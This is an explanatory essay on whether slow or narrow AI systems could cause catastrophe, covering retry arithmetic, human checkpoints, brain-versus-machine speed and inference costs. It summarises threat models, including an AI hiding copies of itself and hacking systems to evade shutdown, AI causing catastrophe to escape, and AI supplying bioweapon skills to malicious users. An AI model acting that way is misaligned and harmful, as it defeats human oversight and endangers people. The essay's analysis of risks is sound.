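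The slow program does its damage because the city takes even longer to notice it. The month the program spent thinking doesn't matter, because the harm began only after it had finished. If it had thought for a year, the city would have been no safer unless somebody used that time to check its reasoning. Slowness protects people when the machine must take many steps to cause the harm. If the program had needed 40 monthly decisions to do the same damage, officials would have had time to stop it.

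People can also use machines to respond faster, as an operator does with a relief valve. AI Impacts gives this as a counterargument, since AI will probably help people detect and respond to dangers faster, as well as bring on new dangers faster. But the operator then depends on the valve, and if it is broken, he will find out only when he needs it.

AI Impacts also objects that arguments about speed seem to justify worry about many technologies without showing which ones deserve it. The same objection applies to the condition, since asbestos would have failed it for decades. The condition tests whether people could stop a harm in time, not how likely a machine is to start one.

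Institutions can respond too slowly to a dangerous machine even when its development takes years. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna answered sceptics who dismiss the danger because they doubt that a machine could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed us. She thought such an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but expected general AI to threaten humanity's existence even if it were impossible. She argued that governments and universities respond slowly and might not keep up with a machine that took months or even years to reach human level. She was writing about whole minds with goals of their own, but a government that takes three years to change a regulation would be just as slow to regulate a narrow machine.

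One of Krakovna's examples involves a very limited program, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones. Researchers used it to design an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. The algorithm produced a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers and used them to generate the required pattern. Anyone who tested only the output would have noticed nothing wrong until they moved the circuit away from the computers.

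### What can fill the gaps

A partial mind may lack abilities that a harmful plan requires, but these can come from a human user, delegated authority, other software or, to a lesser extent, more copies of the same machine.

A limited model may be dangerous if it supplies the one skill a malicious user lacks. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of a malicious expert who wants to develop a new biological weapon and needs a model that is strong in biology, but not one that can do everything a person can. The model also needs little purpose of its own, because its users can supply the aim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of possible chemical weapons instead. Someone would still have had to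 make the substances and use them, which is a large part of the work.

A machine with limited abilities can still do great harm if people give it enough authority, because it doesn't have to break into a system if the owner has given it the password. In a 2015 essay, *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett wrote that his main worry about AI was that people would give clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. He did not expect brilliant machines to take power from us. Some critics of talk about superintelligence make a similar point. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their view, present and near-future AI is a serious danger to society only in combination with human limitations, such as a willingness to believe the hype. These critics want people to pay less attention to imagined superhuman machines, but their argument is also a reason to worry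 about limited ones.

People might grant this authority for many reasons. Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, lists competition and profit, crime, ethical conviction, confidence that the machine is safe, and desperation, such as that of a dying person who hopes the machine can help. He also describes a machine that officially only advises a company. Its advice has never been wrong, and no employee wants to risk their job by going against it, so in practice it runs the company. Sotala had a general AI in mind, but a narrow program with a good record could gain the same influence over one kind of decision. People who trust the program would probably also check it less, and so take longer to notice a problem.

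Other software can cover gaps that are specific and easy to describe. The forgetful program could keep its notes in a file, and a program that is bad at arithmetic could use a calculator. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger imagine a computer virus combined with narrow AI. The virus already copies itself, and the AI adapts it to different hardware and reads a victim's email so that it can write convincing messages in the same style. Neither part has general intelligence. They argue that the danger depends on how many devices the virus reaches and how powerful those devices are, and that it would not need to reach many if those devices controlled nuclear weapons.

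Running more copies of a program allows more work and more attempts, but may not make up for abilities the program lacks. If it cannot recognise a forged document, a thousand copies will all be fooled by the same forgery. Copies are most useful when one success among many attempts is enough, or when each copy works with a different person or tool.

A limited machine's dependence on outside help gives defenders chances to detect or stop it. A human accomplice may back out or confess, and an institution can take back authority it has granted. Software usually leaves records, and a thousand copies need computers that somebody has to pay for. Turchin and Denkenberger infer that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not apply to narrow AI, because it depends mainly on people. In many cases, it will be more useful to monitor the person using the software than the software itself.

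### How much ability is enough

If a machine can borrow some abilities, we need to know which ones it must have itself and how good it must be at them. Sotala argues that people fear superintelligence because it would, by definition, have whatever abilities it needed to take over the world. A machine with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, he argues, even if it seemed stupid in every other way. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but admits that he has no complete list.

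How capable a machine must be to do great harm depends on the defences against it. Suppose that the forgetful program needs 30 days to turn a published software flaw into a working attack. A bank that repairs its software within a week is safe from it, while a hospital that takes a year is exposed for 11 months. If the bank dismissed its security staff, the program could become dangerous to it without improving. Sotala's own example is biological warfare, where the level of ability that would pose a major risk depends on how well the world can defend itself. He adds that someone of ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear arsenal.

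He also separates taking over the world from doing terrible damage to it. He defines a "Major Strategic Advantage" as enough power to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. A machine might act long before it was likely to win. It might have a 5% chance of success now but expect a rival to cut this to 2% if it waits. If it cares only about success, it will act now, despite a 95% chance of failure. A failed attempt could still kill millions of people. This scenario assumes the machine has long-term aims and can estimate its chances, so it doesn't apply to most partial minds.

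Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how capable the machine is. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, which is a stricter definition than Sotala's.

| Level of AI | Examples of the dangers they list |
|---|---|
| Existing narrow AI | An accident in critical infrastructure; AI used in dangerous biotechnology |
| More capable narrow AI in robots and drones | A wrong command to a robot army; swarms of small killer drones; ransomware that improves itself |
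| AI somewhat above human level | The machine turns on its makers, or causes a catastrophe in order to escape |
| AI with global power | The machine pursues a goal that has no room for people |

In the upper rows, the catastrophe nearly always begins with human error, malice or risk-taking, and machines acquire dangerous aims of their own only further down. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the probabilities to later work, so their list shows that dangers from narrow AI are conceivable and varied, but not that any of them is likely. Several also depend on people first building huge amounts of hardware. For example, Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a computer virus could cause extinction if it took over billions of sophisticated robots.

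The publication Transformer predicts that if the abilities of AI systems stay as uneven as they have been, the first society-wide risks should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the rest. It compares these systems to a toddler with a gun.

The comparison supports only part of the claim. A toddler with a gun can kill someone because the gun supplies nearly all the necessary ability, but the harm is limited to what the gun can do. Similarly, a narrow machine could cause a catastrophe only if what it is good at, or what it controls, can do harm on that scale. Biology and nuclear weapons meet this requirement, but most of what narrow AI does falls well short of it. Transformer's other examples, including lost work for translators and the possible role of a flattering chatbot in several suicides, are real but much smaller in scale. Transformer also concedes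 that loss of control depends on AGI. This is probably right about a machine that has to escape from people who are trying to contain it, but it understates the danger of limited machines if people can also lose control by giving it away, as in Sotala's company.

### Twenty steps

Critics can answer that an ambitious plan requires many abilities, and that one serious weakness is enough to ruin it. In the discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post against AI doom, a participant argued that an agent would have to be close to the best in every relevant area to conquer the world. Hardly any human comes near this, and he thought it very unlikely that a machine would. Another participant replied that a general-purpose AI tends to improve in all these areas together. Current models' scores are uneven enough to cast doubt on this reply, though a catastrophe may require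 fewer abilities than a conquest.

At first, the arithmetic supports the critics' view. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, the machine has a 90% chance of succeeding at each, and a single failure ruins the plan. The chance of completing it is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12.2%, so a machine that seems quite reliable would fail about seven times out of eight.

But a machine may be able to try again. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that all ten fail is 0.878 to the power 10, or about 27%, so at least one succeeds about 73% of the time. The machine does even better if it can tell when a step has failed and retry it once. Its chance of completing each step then rises to 99%, and its chance of completing all 20 steps in a single run rises to 82%.

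These figures apply only if the machine can do every step at least some of the time. If the plan includes a step it can never do, its chance of success is zero however many times it tries. Someone or something else has to do that step, so a single human helper can be more useful than any number of copies of the machine.

Attempts are also rarely independent. Copies of one program have the same training and the same blind spots, so a defence that stops one copy usually stops the others. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the target has a defence this machine can never pass, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 61% of the time. The average chance of success per attempt is still about 12%. But the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is only about 20%, because there is an 80% chance that none of them can.

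A failed attack can also alert defenders, who may repair the weakness, call the police or cut the machine off.

| Ten attempts at a plan with a 12% chance each time | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and nobody reacts | 73% |
| Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the campaign | 40% |
| Each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign | 22% |
| The target has an 80% chance of being out of reach | 20% |

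Defenders can learn from each failed attack, which hurts a slow machine more than a fast one because they have longer to learn. A criminal who doesn't care which company he robs is in a better position, because he can attack ten unconnected companies. One company's defences tell him little about the next, and the victims may never share what they learned, so his chance of robbing at least one returns to about 73%. Retrying therefore helps more in widespread crime than in an attack on one well-guarded target, and it helps least in a plan whose first failure would alarm the whole world.

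The calculation also leaves out any harm a plan does before its last step. A 20-step plan to seize a country might fail at step 15, after step 14 has shut down the hospitals.

### People who could do it already

Another objection is that it seems odd to expect great harm from an incomplete machine mind when so many complete human minds do so little. Billions of people have memory, hands and years of experience. Many thousands of them understand dangerous diseases or know how to break into computers, and for decades a few have had authority over nuclear weapons. Yet catastrophes caused by individuals or small groups are extremely rare.

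This is a serious objection, since ability alone doesn't produce catastrophe. AI Impacts makes the related point that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. But part of the reason such people do little harm is that very few of them want to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people have the skills for some terrible attack and that one person in a million would attempt it. The expected number of attackers is 0.01, so probably nobody would try. If AI systems extend the same skills to ten million people, the expected number is ten. If each attacker has the 12% chance of completing a 20-step plan, we would expect about one success.

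The real figures are unknown, and the example makes two assumptions that favour the attackers. It assumes that the system gives a beginner everything an expert has, although some of that expertise is manual skill, and that people who want to kill are as patient and well organised as those who don't. If the system supplies only half the skills, most of the ten will fail. The example shows only that the past rarity of catastrophes caused by people is weaker evidence about the future if the number of people with dangerous skills is rising.

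A limited machine could also do harm if people delegate authority to it. A human official can recognize a monstrous order and refuse it, and fear of prison restrains people who have no conscience. A partial mind might see nothing unusual in the order. However, engineers can test a program thousands of times before giving it any power, which they cannot do with an official. How far this testing makes up for the program's lack of judgment depends on whether the tests include the situation that later arises.

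### Checkpoints

The objection most relevant to slow machines is that people would have many chances to intervene. Swoboda and colleagues call the general version the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and assemble it from several critics' remarks about superintelligence. Steven Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful computer. The AI researcher Blake Richards and others argued that even a superintelligence would rely on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could reconsider at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to destroy them and turn it off. He has since said that AI could kill large numbers of people, mainly through misuse.

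In the reconstructed argument, a dangerous machine has to pass a series of checkpoints, and people could prevent disaster at each one. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of the later checkpoints because a superintelligence could get round them. It could hack into weapons systems, make money on financial markets, or hide copies of itself before anyone tried to turn it off.

None of this applies to a slow and partial machine. The forgetful program will not foresee an attempt to shut it down, and an engineer can stop it before it finishes its next thought. The checkpoints argument is therefore much stronger for limited machines than for the superintelligence it was meant to address.

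This argument's weak point is its assumption that every checkpoint is a new opportunity to discover the danger. Suppose a slow project goes through ten reviews, each with a 30% chance of discovering the danger. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. But reviewers can share blind spots, just as copies of a program can. If all ten reviews rely on the same measurement and it misses the danger, the project will pass all of them. In the city water case, officials might have met every month for two years and still found nothing, because nobody had tested any blood.

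Swoboda and colleagues see more hope in developers choosing not to build a dangerous machine, but they identify two obstacles. Developers may not recognise that a system is dangerous, since new abilities can appear unexpectedly and nobody fully understands how these systems work. Competition may also lead companies to play down a risk they do recognise. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no leading laboratory joined.

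The danger of a limited machine may be harder to recognize than that of a superintelligence. A company that proposed to build a superintelligence would provoke an argument about safety, but a program that schedules repairs or sorts applications can go into use without one because everyone can see how limited it is.

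## How fast machines think, measured against people

How fast AI systems are compared with people depends on the measure. The electronics in today's systems run millions of times faster than brain cells, and the leading language models write about a dozen times faster than people talk. But on a hard question, the same models may think for minutes before they start writing an answer.

### Neurons and transistors

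People who expect machine minds to be extremely fast often start by comparing processors with neurons. A modern processor's clock runs at two billion cycles a second, about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. Some conclude that a digital mind could one day think ten million times faster than we do, which would give it almost four months of thought in one of our seconds.

The ratio depends heavily on which firing rate we use. Two hundred firings a second is close to the maximum for a neuron, and *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) gives the average in the cortex as only a few. At two a second, the ratio is a billion.

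A bigger problem is that a thought takes many firings or ticks, and the number can differ between a brain and a processor. Suppose a language model writes 50 tokens a second on processors that tick two billion times a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the model writes about 37 words a second and the processor ticks some 53 million times per word. Someone who speaks 160 words a minute has time for at most 75 firings in a row per word. The processor's parts are ten million times faster, but it uses about 700,000 times as many ticks per word as the speaker has firings, so the model is only 14 times faster than the speaker. A different program on the same processor would give a different ratio. Kelly's claim that machines made of other materials cannot match a brain in real time has the same problem, because the material does not determine how many steps a task takes.

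Even within one brain, the speed of the parts is a poor guide to the speed of the whole. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about ten bits of information a second, the same figure they calculate for everything a person does.

### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, collected measurements from almost a century of research and asked how many bits per second people produce or take in while doing a task.

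"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" gives the example of a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits a second. The paper also describes a contestant who studies a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2 to the power 65 possible arrangements, so the contestant takes in about 65 bits, or 11.8 a second. The similar rates suggest that finger speed is not what limits the typist.

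Some activities in the survey differ from ten bits a second. Memorising binary digits comes to about 5 bits a second and reading English to between 28 and 45. The survey lists listening at 13 and speech at 39, although listeners generally keep up with speakers, so the method of counting can change the result by a factor of three. The figure of ten is best read as an order of magnitude.

The rate also leaves out most of what the brain does. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only information that changes the outcome of the task. A typist's choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard they press it does not. Zheng and Meister say they could not define a rate for activities such as dancing or dreaming.

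A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then chooses one of 30 legal moves produces about five bits, or 0.004 bits per second. A typist's rate is about 2,500 times higher, but the gap is not a difference in thinking speed. The rate measures how quickly decisions come out, and a hard decision can take a great deal of work.

Some critics object that people absorb far more than this without noticing. Zheng and Meister answer with an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which partly rewired their visual cortex. They calculate that even if the kittens learned the new pattern perfectly, they acquired only about two bits. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that the dispute continues. It matters little for a comparison with machines, because converting a language model's output into bits in the same way as the typist's gives the same ratio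 as counting words.

### The computation a brain needs

Another approach is to estimate how much computing power it would take to do what a brain does. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He gave most weight to estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The other methods were calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy supply, looking at how much its parts communicate, and scaling up from a part that engineers can already imitate, such as the retina.

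Carlsmith found estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second plausible for matching the human brain. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ below 10%. He warned that these numbers are uncertain because neuroscientists do not agree on them.

Carlsmith lists a chip, the V100, that cost about $10,000 and performed about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even if someone had perfect software for running one human-level mind on it, the plausible range is too wide for us to know whether the machine would be slow.

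| Operations a second needed to match a brain | Speed of the mind on one such chip | Time for a day's thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 times human speed | 2.4 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | A tenth of human speed | 10 days |
| 10¹⁷ | A thousandth of human speed | 2.7 years |

The table assumes that only arithmetic speed limits the chip. Carlsmith deliberately made the same assumption, but said that real machines would also need enough memory and a way to move data quickly. More chips would help only if the work could be split between them.

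His estimate also doesn't include the work of finding the software, which he thought might be very hard to create. The Fugaku supercomputer performs about four times as many operations a second as the top of his range, but it ran the mouse simulation far slower than real time. But a machine might need fewer operations than he estimated by any of his methods, since the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's.

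### Two thousand words a minute

Direct measurements of language models avoid these problems. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of test results from the AI measurement company Artificial Analysis, lists the September model's output speed as 45 to 49 tokens a second. At 45 tokens a second, the model writes 2,700 tokens a minute, or about 2,000 words.

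Zheng and Meister give 160 words a minute as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation. Astra writes almost 13 times faster than that, and 17 times faster than the typist in their paper. Their figures for reading, converted at five bits a word, are about 340 to 540 words a minute, so Astra writes roughly four to six times faster than a quick reader can read. A person who supervises Astra by reading everything it writes will fall behind, even if only one copy is running.

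Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is slightly faster, at 52.8 tokens a second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Both rates are far below ten million times human speed.

Users never see much of what these models write. Companies train their leading models to reason at length before they answer, and the models write this reasoning token by token, as they do the answer. Users can usually set how much effort a model makes. Artificial Analysis tested Astra at five effort settings on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in professional work, programming, science and general knowledge.

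| Effort setting | Index score | Tokens a second | Wait before the answer begins | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 49 | 3 seconds | 3.1 minutes |
| Medium | 52 | 46 | 6 seconds | 6.6 minutes |
| High | 55 | 48 | 37 seconds | 8.0 minutes |
| Extra high | 55 | 47 | 97 seconds | 9.4 minutes |
| Maximum | 57 | 45 | 200 seconds | 19.2 minutes |

Tokens per second hardly change between settings, but the time per task rises sixfold. During a 200-second wait, the model can write about 9,000 tokens, or nearly 7,000 words, before the user sees anything.

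For a 300-word answer, Astra at its maximum setting needs 200 seconds to think and another nine to write. That is 86 words a minute, slower than the typist. At the low setting the same answer takes about 11 seconds, or 1,600 words a minute. But the typist is only copying. A person answering a question also has to think first, and might need an hour for one that takes Astra 200 seconds.

The choice of measure can also change which of two models looks faster. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5, at maximum effort, began its answer after 23 seconds, much sooner than Astra. It also writes more tokens per second than Astra. But it averaged 25.5 minutes per task on the index, six minutes longer than Astra, and scored lower.

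Such reversals happen partly because some models write more than others. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Astra used about 27,000 output tokens per task and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 about 78,000, for the same score. At 45 tokens a second, Astra would write for 10 minutes and Fable for 29. Fable would have to write almost three times as fast as Astra to finish at the same time.

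### Whole tasks

Whether a machine is slow at a task depends on how long people take to do it, and developers publish more timings of models than of people. OpenAI used simulated response times to compare two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. OpenAI also advertises Astra as doing many time-consuming chores "faster than you can".

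These timings show that Astra is faster than its predecessor, but comparing it with a person also requires knowing how long the person takes. If a person needs an hour for one of these tasks, a model that takes 40 minutes is one and a half times as fast. If the person needs ten minutes, the model is slow at that task, working at a quarter of human speed even though it writes 2,000 words a minute. Task horizons cannot show which is faster, because they measure how long a task takes people, not how long the model runs.

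A model that writes quickly can still be slow to finish a task. An agent plans, acts, checks the result, corrects it and tries again. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* points out that each step has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up. An agent that takes 60 steps, each with ten seconds of writing and five seconds of waiting for a web page or another program, would finish in 15 minutes. If the model wrote two and a half times faster, the agent would still need nine minutes, because the waiting time would not change.

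Companies have begun to sell speed separately. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode that produces two and a half times as many tokens a second from the same model, for a higher price. OpenAI followed in March with a mode that ran one and a half times faster. By November it offered an "Ultrafast" mode for its newest models. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi* describes this mode as up to four and a half times faster than standard, though it uses up a customer's allowance sooner.

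### Costly and few

If a model becomes more able by thinking longer, each answer costs more to produce. The philosopher Toby Ord examines the consequences in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Until about 2024, companies improved their models mainly by using more computation to train them. Reports then suggested that this was bringing smaller gains, while OpenAI's o1 model did better at mathematics when it used more computation on each problem. As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that a hundred times more computation per answer improves a model about as much as 25 times more training.

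Developers need a huge number of chips to train a leading model, and they can use the same chips to run it afterwards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies. But if each answer takes a hundred times more computation, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks.

The price would also rise, by up to ten times for each tenfold increase in computation. Ord concludes that the first systems to reach human level might cost more than the people they could replace. Researchers could then study such a system, or show it to political leaders, before it was cheap enough to transform society. Thieves would also gain less from stealing a model, because they would still have to pay to run it.

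A system that is expensive to run need not be slow, however. If a developer spends a hundred times more computation on one longer chain of reasoning, the answer takes about a hundred times as long. The developer can instead run a hundred attempts in parallel and pick the best, which uses as much computation but takes hardly any extra time. The second method works best when answers are easy to check, as in programming.

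High prices also protect people better against widespread misuse than against a single attack. Ord notes that a user could spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks, although with the methods available when he wrote, results often stopped improving well before that point. A government or a rich criminal group might pay that much for one attack, but thousands of ordinary fraudsters could not afford it.

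Ord noted that the costly period might be short or might never happen. A developer can let a model think for a long time, then train a new model to give the same answers directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It used a slow search to find good moves, learned to pick those moves without the search, and then used that improved skill to search again. With this method, the developer pays for much of the long thinking during training, and users get the benefit cheaply.

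The results for Astra fit the first part of his argument. Between the low and maximum settings, its output on the index grew from 10.3 million tokens to 54.3 million, and its score rose by 14 points. The last step, from extra high to maximum, used 68% more tokens and added two points.

At the maximum setting, Artificial Analysis paid $6.24 for an average task of 19.2 minutes, or about $20 for each hour Astra ran. That is close to an ordinary hourly wage in a rich country, which doesn't suggest a system that is a hundred times too expensive. But Astra fails many of the tasks and is only a partial mind, so its price is weak evidence of what the first complete one would cost.

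### A hundredth of human speed

A system that could do everything an office worker can, but at a hundredth of the speed, would need 800 hours for a job that takes a person eight. Running day and night, it would finish in about 33 days.

This is nearly the forgetful program with its memory restored. That program is about ninety times slower than a professional per hour of running time but only thirty times slower per day, because the professional stops after eight hours and the program does not. A slow machine can therefore make up part of its handicap by running continuously.

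A company that runs 10,000 copies of the system gets as much work done as 100 people who never stop, or about 420 who work 40 hours a week. If it starts 300 copies on new jobs each day, then after the first month it receives 300 finished jobs a day, each started 33 days earlier.

Those copies don't finish a serial job any sooner, just as extra copies of the forgetful program didn't help with its ten-step job. The system would be hopeless at running a negotiation but quite useful for searching old software for flaws.

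A shortage of computing power can result in many slow copies of a system or a few fast ones. Chips that could run a million copies at human speed would run them at a hundredth of that speed if each copy had to write a hundred times as much to do the same work. If each copy instead used a hundred times as many chips, the same hardware could run 10,000 copies at human speed. Total output is the same in both cases, but people trying to stop the system would have much more time in the first if its plan had many steps that must happen in order.

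### When the price reaches a wage

A system that costs far more than a person could match the person's wage within a few years if prices fall fast enough. Suppose a system charges $5,000 for work that a person does in an hour for $50, or 100 times as much. If its price falls tenfold a year, it will match the person's wage after two years. If its price falls fivefold a year, it will do so shortly before the end of the third year.

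In general, if a system costs *C* times too much and prices fall by a factor *r* each year, it reaches parity after

log *C* / log *r*

years.

| Yearly fall in price | 10 times too expensive | 100 times too expensive | 1,000 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| Fivefold | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Twofold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10.0 years |

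The yearly fall in price matters about as much as the starting price. We have to estimate it from the price of a fixed level of ability, because the price of the best model can rise. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra as its leading model in September, it charged two and a half times as much per token. Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task rose by only about 60%, because Astra used fewer tokens, and that Astra scored six points higher.

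The price of a fixed score then fell sixfold in eleven weeks. On November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that the new Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as the September Astra, at $1.01 per task instead of $6.24.

This comparison overstates the trend, however, because the September Astra reached 57 only at its least efficient setting. At the high setting it scored 55 with fewer than half the tokens, so a buyer willing to give up two points could have saved a good deal of money in September. Two products from one company over eleven weeks are also too little evidence for a yearly rate, particularly since a company can cut its prices to win customers.

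OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than the old one on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20%, so most of the saving must have come from something else. OpenAI says that the new models need fewer output tokens.

Tests can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Developers know roughly what the well-known tests contain and work to lower the cost of doing well on them. A system that handles a whole job, including the parts nobody thought to test, might become cheaper much more slowly. The two to three years in the example are possible, but these prices cannot confirm them.

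A machine can become cheaper without becoming faster. A model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer is both cheaper and faster, but cheaper chips let the owner run more copies at the same speed. A company can also lower its price by serving more customers at once, which slows the answers down, or charge more for a fast mode. A system that starts out 100 times as expensive as a person and 100 times slower could, after two years, cost no more than a person but still take 33 days to do a person's day of work.

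### A mind on a gaming card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, predicts that language models will never become superintelligent, however much computation people give them. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of learning program that works more like the brain's cortex. He guesses that such a program could think as well and as fast as a person on a single gaming graphics card, and that the same card could also train it.

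His main evidence is the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts life as a roughly uniform learning system. Its design must be simple enough to fit in our genes, which have changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Brains with this one design still learned farming, science and rocketry. He argues that a learning method far more powerful than today's must therefore exist, and that nobody has worked out what it is.

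Critics ask why nobody has found it, with so much money at stake. Byrnes answers that some simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, take a long time to discover. He admits that existing simulations based on theories of the cortex are unimpressive toys.

The brain shows that such a method is possible, but not that it would fit on a graphics card. The V100 chip could match a brain if the true computing requirement lies near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, but it would be ten times too slow at his middle estimate.

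Memory could be a bigger obstacle. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper limit on what the brain can store, based on about 10¹⁴ connections holding roughly five bits each. That comes to more than 60 terabytes, around two thousand times the few dozen gigabytes on a gaming card. A mind could fit on such a card only if Byrnes is right that it can manage with a tiny fraction of the brain's maximum storage.

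Zheng and Meister's figure gives some support to his view. A person who takes in 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day over 80 years takes in about two gigabytes, which would easily fit on the card. But the figure counts only the bits that affect a person's performance in a task, and nobody knows how much more the brain has to store to use them.

Byrnes calls his graphics card estimate a guess and does not defend it in detail in the essay. He accepts that he could be wrong about language models. He thinks human-level AI is probably 5 to 25 years away, but adds that nobody really knows. There is no working example of the program he describes, whereas Ord's argument starts from systems people already use.

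If Byrnes is right, the first human-level system would be cheap and would run at human speed from the beginning. He expects tens of thousands of people or groups around the world to be able to train one, and existing chips to be able to run hundreds of millions of copies. He also thinks it might take no more than 30 person-years of research to get from a program that looks irrelevant to one far beyond human ability. Governments expecting a few slow, expensive machines in large data centres would then have very little time to prepare.

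## Tests of what incomplete AI systems can do

Byrnes's program does not exist yet, so researchers can test only systems already in use, nearly all of which are fast and incomplete. In controlled tests, these systems have helped beginners in a laboratory, attacked a simulated computer network, tried to change people's minds and commanded imaginary nuclear arsenals.

### How uneven current models are

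A task horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit, developed the measure. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers timed experts on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how the results become a horizon. METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people need. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

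1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long. The curve of success rate against task length is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the model should complete 20% of tasks that take people ten hours, five times its 50% horizon. A hospital that wants to rely on the model should judge it by its 80% horizon. But a criminal who can recognise a success and try again may find the model useful for ten-hour tasks, unless the same defence stops every attempt.

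The 2025 paper put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes, and found that the horizons of leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

These figures come from software and research work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other activities, including driving and operating a computer, because AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. A model with a 16-hour horizon in software may therefore be unable to do other jobs that take a person 16 hours.

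The ability-by-ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave to two OpenAI models show the unevenness more directly.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
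| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in two years, but the scores for speed and for storing memories did not change. Speed is worth only ten points, and few of the other points depend on it, so a mind with every ability of an educated adult, but slow at all of them, could probably still score more than 80.

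The table is now old, but researchers still use it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its scores for a leading model from Hendrycks and colleagues. Newer models have probably filled some of the gaps.

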